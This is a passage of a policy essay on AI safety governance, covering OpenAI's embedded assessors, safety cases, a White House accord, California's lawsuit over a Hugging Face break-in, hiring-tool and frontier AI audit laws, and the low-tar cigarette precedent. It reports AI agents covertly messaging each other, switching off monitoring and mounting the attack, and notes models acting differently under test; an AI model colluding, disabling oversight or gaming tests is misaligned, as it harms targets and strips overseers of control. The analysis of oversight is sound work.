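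Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned that idea into a pledge in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. They could follow a model's development, read internal records and talk to the people doing the work, whether or not a release was coming. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September.

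Two months later OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the arrangement a pilot.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, is planned |
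| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some of what it learns |

The arrangement gives assessors far more access than OpenAI gave METR in June. They can see unfinished models, training data, source code and monitoring records if their task requires it. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the company's right to explain publicly what it could not examine as essential to the deal.

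Critics replied that no employee works under such conditions. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any serious conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

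The restriction on conversations matters because of how OpenAI failed in the spring. Some of its staff saw the agents' messages in late May, but the people who needed to know did not understand the danger. An outsider could have discovered this by reading internal messages or talking to the right engineer, but even a thorough examination of the model would probably have missed it.

Another rule bars Apollo from publishing anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer might tell an assessor, for example, that a monitor was off for a weekend. The assessor can report this if the logs show it. If the logs are missing, the assessor needs OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule is reasonable because employees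 can be wrong, but it gives OpenAI considerable control over the hardest cases, where Apollo has no independent evidence.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) had argued before the November terms came out that giving an evaluator access does not by itself produce a finding others can rely on. The evaluator must also know what question it is answering, be able to collect the records needed to answer it, and be free to publish an unwelcome result. The terms meet the first of these conditions fairly well and the other two only partly.

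Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which he takes as a good sign about its motives. Still, an assessor is in an awkward position if the developer might want to buy it or if it hopes for a second contract.

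### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI has also proposed that developers make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Green's proposal puts it on government agencies.

Apollo's assignment at OpenAI gives a good idea of what such an argument contains. It will test four claims.

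1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its controls.
2. Strong tests do not bring out attempts at subversion.
3. The model has not attempted subversion while the company was using it.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the monitors would detect it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose that staff think there is a 10% chance that a model has tried to subvert its controls. If the monitors would catch such an attempt only half the time, a clean record lowers that chance to about 5%. If they would catch it 95% of the time, a clean record lowers it to about 0.5%. OpenAI's report in October that agents had switched off monitoring therefore weakens both claims.

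A safety case could have helped in May. To continue training, somebody at OpenAI would have had to explain why agents that were supposed to work alone were leaving messages for each other. But this would have worked only if the people writing the case had heard about the messages and the people judging it were willing to reject it.

OpenAI has not solved the problem of who should judge whether to continue. The embedded assessors can supply evidence and publicly criticise the result, but the company's leaders still decide. In Britain, by contrast, the operator of an offshore oil platform writes the safety case, and a regulator has to accept it before the platform can operate. The operator should write the safety case because it knows the platform best, but it is poorly placed to judge its own work.

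OpenAI's proposal is still useful to a future regulator, because it is much easier to review a document that companies already know how to write. Published frameworks helped SB 53 in this way, though that law also shows the danger of letting companies decide what the documents contain.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies and unveiled a document signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The signatories promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the steps as voluntary and the document as a signal that no government regulation was coming for now.

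NPR also found that prospective evaluators doubted how much they could deliver. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to learn anything from a test that holds outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, said that researchers had not worked out how to properly evaluate even the simplest AI, and that results became less reliable as systems grew to include several agents. The Hugging Face attack involved such a system, since agents that OpenAI tested separately had started to work together.

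The accord may already have weakened one promise. When OpenAI announced its pilot with four assessors, it said that the work supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge of employee-level access, made on 12 September. Employee-level access is a demanding standard that critics can check, whereas a company can satisfy the accord by working with an outside evaluator on almost any terms. Mowshowitz hopes that the pilot will lead to the access Altman originally pledged. He also thinks people should be glad of the pilot, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

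### California's lawsuit and the other inquiries

Meanwhile, public authorities had begun to use their existing powers. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices in the United States, opened a probe, and inquiries also began in the US Senate and in Australia. In California, Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. He served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November.

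Bonta is suing OpenAI under general laws rather than a law about AI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the two grounds as public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large, and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it did so under strict controls and constant oversight. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has responded openly and strengthened its safeguards.

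If Bonta wins, a judge could order specific changes to how OpenAI tests its models, which could be stricter than anything in SB 53. But Bonta has to prove his allegations first, and the case began four months after the break-in, so any safety improvements it brings would come slowly.

The suit also gives voluntary promises some legal force. OpenAI chose to describe its testing as carefully controlled, and the state could then argue that the description was deceptive. Bonta also used OpenAI's later disclosures about disabled monitoring and the difficulty of supervising capable models as part of his case. Here voluntary measures helped governance, though probably not as the company intended. Other companies may now promise and publish less. A legal duty to report such incidents would remove much of that temptation.

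### Whether the pressure for new rules eased

The official inquiries are the best evidence that the break-ins opened the way to governance. California had strong financial reasons to leave the industry alone. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, seven weeks after the White House accord and on the same day OpenAI announced its assessors. The voluntary measures evidently did not persuade him that the problem was solved. But at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, so the company might well have faced more lawsuits even without the break-in.

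It is more plausible that voluntary measures relieved the pressure for new legislation. The accord came during an intense debate about regulation and gave the government something to announce other than a law. The White House had already ruled out mandatory licensing in June, so the accord would have had little to displace if nothing had changed since then. But a series of break-ins can give a hopeless bill a chance, and a voluntary agreement does the most damage when it arrives just as that chance has risen. No document shows that the accord stopped a particular bill, and the companies did not all argue against new rules. Business Standard notes that technology companies have called for independent assessments and more government oversight, even though most testing still takes place in-house.

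Some people think no new law is needed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, regards AI safety as an engineering problem, as do others. The Hugging Face attack supports the case against new laws more than one might expect. Hugging Face's own security team and software stopped the intrusion without help from any regulator. Most of what OpenAI needed to do next was engineering, which legislators could hardly have specified in advance. Even California's lawsuit, the toughest official response so far, relies on general laws much older than AI.

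The weak point in this view is OpenAI's decision in the second week of July to restart its tests. Its engineers had found a security problem, repaired what they understood and rebuilt the server. Somebody judged that this was enough, although other staff had seen signs of a larger problem in May. Better engineering would have made the decision less dangerous, but it would not have settled who should make it or given Hugging Face, which bore part of the risk, a say.

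## Mandatory audits of hiring tools and frontier AI

OpenAI's embedded assessors work at the company by invitation, on terms it helped to write. A law can require outside scrutiny instead. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and California passed two laws about who may do such work. None of these laws has produced an audit yet. But New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, long enough for researchers and a state watchdog to check what happened.

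### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that employers use to screen people for jobs or promotions, such as a program that scores résumés. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm. According to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), an employer's main duties are to commission an audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. Fines start at $500 for a first violation. The employer or the software's vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

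The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 1,000 men and 800 women apply for a job and the tool recommends 300 men and 200 women, the selection rates are 30% and 25%, so the women's impact ratio is 25 ÷ 30, or about 0.83. If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor makes the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

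American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Under that law, an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 once it has published the number. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the published number could help a rejected applicant who sues.

A good ratio can also hide a problem, because it depends heavily on the data used. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules let an audit leave out some past data, such as data from a particular period, if the summary discloses the choice. The rules also let the auditor decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, as in this invented example with two employers.

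| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 100 of 500 (20%) | 140 of 500 (28%) | 1.00 |
| Combined | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 190 of 1,000 (19%) | 0.95 |

Both employers could publish the reassuring 0.95, although women applying to employer A are only half as likely to get through as men.

The ratio also can't show whether the tool picks people who are good at the job, and the law doesn't require a ratio for age or disability. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) include the choice of demographic groups and the reliability of data among the issues that other cities should consider before copying the law. Both work for an auditing firm, so they know the practical difficulties well and would also benefit from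 more demanding audits.

### Missing audits

In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked compliance by having 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice.

The study could not establish that the employers without posted audits were breaking the law. The law applies only when a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, which the city's rules define narrowly as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way. Each employer decides for itself whether its hiring meets this definition, and doesn't have to tell anyone if it decides the law doesn't apply. An employer with no posted audit may use no software, use it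 in a way the law doesn't cover, or be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can learn almost nothing from the absence of an audit.

The definition gives employers an incentive to use human review as an exemption, since an employer can conclude that it needs no audit if a recruiter makes the final choice and treats the score as one factor among several. But a biased tool can sway people who are free to ignore it, as happened in the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues. The law may therefore exempt many of the tools that influence recruiters most.

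Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair. But employers with bad results also had a strong incentive to decide that the law didn't apply to them, because publishing a ratio of 0.5 risks a lawsuit and publishing nothing usually has no consequences. It isn't possible to tell from the published audits which explanation is right.

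The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its enforcement. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department handled complaints badly and made mistakes when it checked companies.

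Some of the department's difficulty came from the law. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explained that the department struggled to identify violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them won't know to file a complaint. But the Comptroller's staff found far more possible violations at the same companies, so better checking would have helped even under the existing law. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) notes that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

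Local Law 144 can be criticized because the city appeared to have regulated hiring software while most employers could carry on as before. It would be a stretch to say that the law also displaced something better, since no stronger city law was obviously about to pass, and a few employers did publish figures that applicants would otherwise never have seen.

### Illinois requires an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. From January 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire a third party every year to check that it has complied. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a danger that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously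 injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Act as the first American law to require such audits of large AI developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require them.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

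The audit checks whether the developer complied with the Act's requirements for its framework and disclosures. It does not directly assess whether a model is safe. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model scores above a certain threshold. The auditor can find out whether the developer ran the tests and added the safeguards. If the developer set the threshold far too high, the auditor can recommend improvements to its procedures but may still have to conclude that it complied.

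This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company with a modest framework will find it easier to get a clean report than one with an ambitious framework. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep many of their more demanding promises in separate voluntary documents, and compulsory audits could encourage more of this.

A bad report does not itself lead to a fine, and the Act gives nobody the power to stop a release because of a bad report. But a developer that breaks its own framework is violating the Act, so the report may help the attorney general find violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the company may worry more about publicity than about the fine. A good report gives the company no immunity from lawsuits.

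### California vets the auditors

California started by regulating AI auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes as a two-tier system. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register for people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. SB 813 creates a higher, optional status for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that the state recognises as expert at assessing AI risks.

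The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone from selling or conducting one of these audits without registering, starting in January 2029. Auditors can't examine their own earlier work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past year. The people doing an audit can't negotiate for a job at the company while the audit is under way. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule. People may therefore still audit a company while hoping to work there, provided they don't negotiate for a job until the audit is over.

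AB 1405 also specifies what an audit report must contain, and the report must identify anything within the audit's scope that the auditor couldn't examine. However, the auditor has to give the report only to the company it audited, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its place on the register, and the state can refer the case to the attorney general.

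SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how to choose verification organisations. An applicant must submit the tests and methods it proposes to use, and the agency must have procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that proves incompetent or compromised. The company under assessment may pay the organisation at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Newsom has since ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines in both laws about a year early.

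The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states explicitly that no developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company can therefore offer the audit as evidence that it was careful, but the person suing can still win.

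The first draft offered companies much more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version in which a private body chosen by the attorney general could certify a model, and the certificate would have given civil immunity for harm the model caused. This was the clearest case of displacement in any of these bills, because an auditor's approval would have replaced a court's judgment and people injured by a certified model would have lost a right they already had. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a later draft, which proposed a new state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards. The enacted law includes neither the immunity nor the commission.

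Dropping the immunity protected the public but also removed the main reason for a developer to take part. A company might still want an audit to impress customers, to help in court, or to keep a promise such as the one in the White House accord. Other California laws will make some audits compulsory. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* mentions SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. The new register could therefore matter more, at first, for companion chatbots than for models that can hack.

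| | New York City: Local Law 144 | Illinois: SB 315 | California: AB 1405 | California: SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the audit compulsory? | Yes, if the employer's tool is covered | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Only if another law requires one | No |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Employer or vendor | Developer | Usually the company being audited | Usually the company being assessed |
| What standard applies? | Impact ratios with no pass mark | The Act's duties, including following the developer's own framework | The relevant state law, using recognised industry standards where they exist | Methods proposed by the auditor and considered by the state |
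| What follows a bad result? | Publication | Publication, and a possible fine if the developer broke the Act | A report to the company | Nothing automatic |
| Does a good result limit liability? | No | No | No | It can count as evidence in court |

Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors. California will license auditors, but it does not require frontier developers to use them. The draft federal "Great American AI Act" would do both, licensing verification organisations and requiring large developers to hire one (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

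### The case for regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did much to develop the idea behind verification organisations. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments don't know enough to write good technical rules for AI and that companies regulating themselves aren't accountable to the public, so they propose dividing the work of regulation.

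1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some harm.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve that outcome.
3. AI companies have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the private regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

The public, through its government, would still decide how much risk to accept. The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways to stay within that limit. They could also change their tests without waiting for a new statute, a serious advantage in a field where a test can become obsolete within months, and could match the salaries that testing experts earn elsewhere.

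Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, promotes a voluntary version. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the California bill. Under Fathom's plan, companies that join and meet the standards receive some protection from liability. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, hopes that independent verifiers can "insulate the facts" about AI from political fights over what to do about them.

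Both plans depend on the government being able to tell good verifiers from bad ones, which is harder when the harms are rare. If a verifier approves faulty lifts, people will soon notice. But suppose a careful AI verifier approves models with a combined 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless one approves models with a combined 1% chance. After five years, the careful verifier has a 99.5% chance of a clean record, and the careless one has a 95% chance (0.99^5). Their records will probably look identical, even though the careless verifier's models are ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe each year. The government would have to judge the verifiers by near misses, or by repeating some of their work.

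### The credit-rating objection

Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, thinks this market would reward the wrong verifiers. *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid an agency to rate their bundles of loans, and if it would not give the top rating, they could go to a more lenient one. The agencies had government approval, like the verifiers in Fathom's plan. But an agency that insisted on high standards would have lost business at once, while the punishment for bad ratings came years later and was never large enough to threaten the agencies' survival.

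In another example with invented figures, a verifier earns $2 million a year from a developer and will lose the contract if it reports a serious problem. If it stays quiet, there is a 5% chance that the state will find out and withdraw a licence worth $20 million. The expected cost of staying quiet is 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million, which is less than a year's income from the contract, so a verifier that cares only about money will say nothing. Banning fees that depend on the result, as Illinois and California do, doesn't change this calculation, because the developer can pay in full for this year's unfavourable report and hire someone else next year.

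Scholl adds that customers may not demand better. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code because they would suffer in a fire. But a company buying an AI model would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it may prefer a verifier that approves new features quickly. Scholl's comparison leaves out that the frontier market has only a few large developers, so an auditor that offends one could lose a large share of its possible income.

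Evaluators already report some of this pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators report having to be careful because they want companies to let them back in, and she wondered what they were leaving out.

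### Replies to Scholl

The most direct reply is to stop the audited company from choosing its auditor. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, shares Scholl's worry about the ratings agencies. She suggests that companies and governments pay into a common pool that pays evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. If the state also assigned the auditors, they could report a problem without losing the next contract. Staying quiet would no longer save them the $2 million in the calculation above, so even a 5% chance of losing their licence would be a good reason to report it.

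Experimental evidence from another industry supports this reply. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. However, an AI safety assessment is much harder to repeat than a measurement of chimney smoke, which anyone with the right instrument can take.

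Scholl anticipated random assignment and thinks it would defeat the purpose of the market, because verifiers would no longer have to compete for clients by improving their methods. This point seems weaker to me than the rest of his argument.

The state could give more work to verifiers whose findings hold up when someone repeats the audit. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy instead of on pleasing developers.

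Paying evaluators from a neutral source would not solve the problem Bauer-Kahan described, because evaluators also need access. Britain's AI Security Institute takes no fees from developers but still depends on their goodwill for access. An auditor is secure only if the law gives it a right of access and the company can't choose a friendlier one. Illinois law gives auditors a right to see documents but lets the developer choose the auditor.

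Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. This can make it harder for an assessor to get the cooperation needed for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will treat voluntary tests as a performance to reassure the public. New York's experience gives some support to both concerns, because its law was formally compulsory but nearly optional in practice.

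California's expert group, which includes Hadfield, has moved towards the critics on who should choose auditors. Newsom had asked it to consider, among other things, placing evaluators inside frontier companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that its recommendations, released on 18 November, include licensing auditors, revoking the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, and considering whether state officials should assign the auditors. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Testing during training would be hard without the continuing access that embedded evaluators have. The group also wants the state to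 be able to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

These are proposals, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until 7 December. Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign any resulting law.

### Which of New York's failures the new laws repair

Illinois has largely fixed the problem of null compliance. Its audit requirement depends on computing power and revenue, not on a company's opinion of how much its software influences a decision. From January 2027, large developers must also file a yearly disclosure with the state, which will publish a list of those that file. If a listed company has no audit report on its website in 2029, the public will have reason to suspect a violation. A developer could still fail to file, but it would risk a penalty of $1,000 a day, and so few companies are that large that its absence from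 the list would be hard to miss.

The small number of companies should also make enforcement easier. New York's department had to find violations among a huge number of employers, many of which had disclosed nothing. Illinois officials will receive a handful of reports, and developers' fees will pay for administering the Act. But the New York department also missed problems at companies it had reviewed, and frontier audits will be much harder to understand than a table of impact ratios, so the Illinois agency will need people who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

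Neither Illinois nor California has yet set a passing standard, which New York also lacks. An Illinois developer can release its next model the same day it receives a damning report, and a California verifier can't stop a release either. The expert group's baseline standards and shutdown power would change this if legislators adopt them.

Yearly audits would also miss much of what happens between visits. At OpenAI, less than two months passed between staff first noticing the agents' messages and the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor who visited in March would have found nothing, and by September the attack had already happened. The Illinois Act partly allows for this by requiring developers to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But developers write these summaries themselves, and they can't report a danger that their leaders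 haven't understood.

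## Filter cigarettes and safer cars

Illinois and California won't know for years whether their audits make AI safer, but two older American remedies for dangerous products have had half a century to show results. Starting in the 1950s, cigarette makers added filters and lowered machine-measured tar levels, but smoking remained as deadly as before. Starting in the 1960s, carmakers installed seat belts, collapsible steering columns and eventually airbags, which saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

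### The smoking machine

In the early 1950s, researchers linked smoking to lung cancer and found that tobacco tar painted on mice could cause tumours. Many people quit, but most smokers couldn't or wouldn't. Health officials reasoned that cigarettes with less tar would probably cause less cancer, which was a sensible guess at the time.

To compare brands, laboratories used a machine that took one two-second, 35-millilitre puff a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), tobacco industry researchers chose these settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, when nearly all cigarettes were unfiltered and much alike.

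In March 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told manufacturers they could advertise tar and nicotine figures if this test supported the figures and the advertisement made no health claims. In a Federal Register notice (2008), the FTC explained that it had wanted uniform figures for comparing brands and had known that no test could copy a human smoker. It never required companies to print the figures, but the major manufacturers agreed among themselves to do so in 1970.

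The average tar yield of American cigarettes, as measured by smoking machines, fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997. The most important design change was a ring of tiny holes in the filter, which let in air that diluted the smoke.

People smoke for nicotine, and a smoker who gets less of it from each puff can take bigger or more frequent puffs. Tar and nicotine come in a fairly fixed ratio, so anyone who makes up the lost nicotine takes in the tar as well. If a fraction *d* of each puff is air, the remaining 1 − *d* is smoke, and the smoker needs a puff 1 ÷ (1 − *d*) times as large to get the same amount of smoke.

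| Brand | Air in each machine puff | Puff needed to match 35 ml of undiluted smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 13% | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Light | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Light 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

Across 32 studies, smokers' puffs averaged 43 millilitres and came about every 34 seconds, so a Marlboro Light smoker could compensate with almost no effort. Hardly anyone can take a 206-millilitre puff, but smokers of the weakest brands could also cover the filter holes with their lips or fingers, usually without knowing the holes were there. When researchers taped over half the holes on one brand, its tar reading rose from 4.4 to 7.0 milligrams, and with all of them covered it reached 12.6. Covering the holes made little difference to people smoking Marlboro Lights, so they probably compensated mainly by taking larger puffs.

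Manufacturers knew all this and put the ventilation holes where the testing machine left them open but a smoker's mouth would easily block them. In 1975 a company researcher comparing Marlboro with Marlboro Lights reported that smokers got the same tar and nicotine from both. Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test, but cigarette engineers created the difference on purpose.

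### What low-tar cigarettes did to health

The National Cancer Institute concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health. It had to explain why several studies had found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar brands.

One explanation is that those smokers differed in other ways. People who choose a low-tar brand for their health may also be more likely to cut down or quit later. Many of the studies also adjusted for the number of cigarettes people smoked each day. If switching to a weaker brand leads someone to smoke more, that adjustment hides part of the harm.

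Two very large American Cancer Society studies, more than 20 years apart, provided a better comparison. Smokers in the later study used brands with much lower tar readings, yet smoking carried a higher risk of lung cancer for them than for smokers in the earlier study, even after researchers allowed for how much and how long people had smoked.

By 2005 low-tar brands made up more than four-fifths of American cigarette sales. Many smokers had switched because they thought the new brands were safer or a step towards quitting. In the first section's inequality, the reduction in risk, m, was about zero, so the cigarettes did net harm if even a few smokers delayed quitting because of them.

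Cigarette makers might have found a better technological fix. Their internal documents describe filters that could remove particular poisons, and catalysts such as palladium that lowered carcinogens in smoke. No company turned these ideas into a product with a proven health benefit. To advertise such a cigarette, a company would have had to admit that its existing ones caused disease, which the industry denied. Companies could use low tar readings to reassure customers without admitting this.

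### The 2006 judgment and the end of the official test

The US Justice Department sued the major tobacco companies under an anti-racketeering law, and Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in August 2006. CNNMoney (2006) quotes her finding that they distorted the truth about light cigarettes "so as to discourage smokers from quitting". According to a summary of her opinion by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the companies recognised internally that smokers used low-tar claims as an excuse for not giving up.

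This is much better evidence of intent than exists for any of the AI cases, because the court could read what the companies had told each other in private. It proves that a technical measure displaced quitting, but it is less certain that the measure also displaced regulation.

The FTC's test gave the companies an argument against regulation by the courts. Smokers of light cigarettes brought a class action, and in 2008 Philip Morris told the Supreme Court that the FTC had required companies to disclose the ratings and had authorised words such as "light". The FTC said it had done neither, and the Court let the suit go ahead. The FTC also found that its apparent approval undermined its warnings, since it was telling people not to trust the numbers while advertisements cited the "FTC Method".

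Yet tobacco law would have been weak even without the smoking-machine test. For more than a decade, members of Congress introduced a bill every year to put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most manufacturers opposed it, and they had plenty of political influence that did not depend on the test.

Correcting the test took far longer than adopting it. In 1994 the FTC asked the National Cancer Institute to convene experts to review the test. The FTC proposed changes in 1997, but the companies wanted to keep the existing method, and health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader review, which became the 2001 monograph. The FTC finally withdrew its guidance in November 2008, after 42 years. All four major manufacturers objected, arguing that it should keep the test until someone approved a replacement. The FTC answered that no replacement was in sight and admitted that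 it lacked the scientific expertise to design one.

Congress passed the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* in June 2009. The act gave the FDA authority over tobacco and banned companies from using the words "light", "mild" and "low" without an order from the agency. The FDA's *Light, Low, Mild or Similar Descriptors* explains that manufacturers must meet rigorous criteria to get an order, so the burden of proof is now on them.

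The companies had until June 2010 to stop using words such as "light" and "low". By then, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2010) complained, Philip Morris had given retailers a document that matched these words to pack colours. Kessler had also ordered the companies to publish corrections, but they appealed. The Department of Justice announced an order for the last of the corrections, which were signs in shops. The order took effect in July 2023, almost 17 years after the judgment.

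### Safer cars by law

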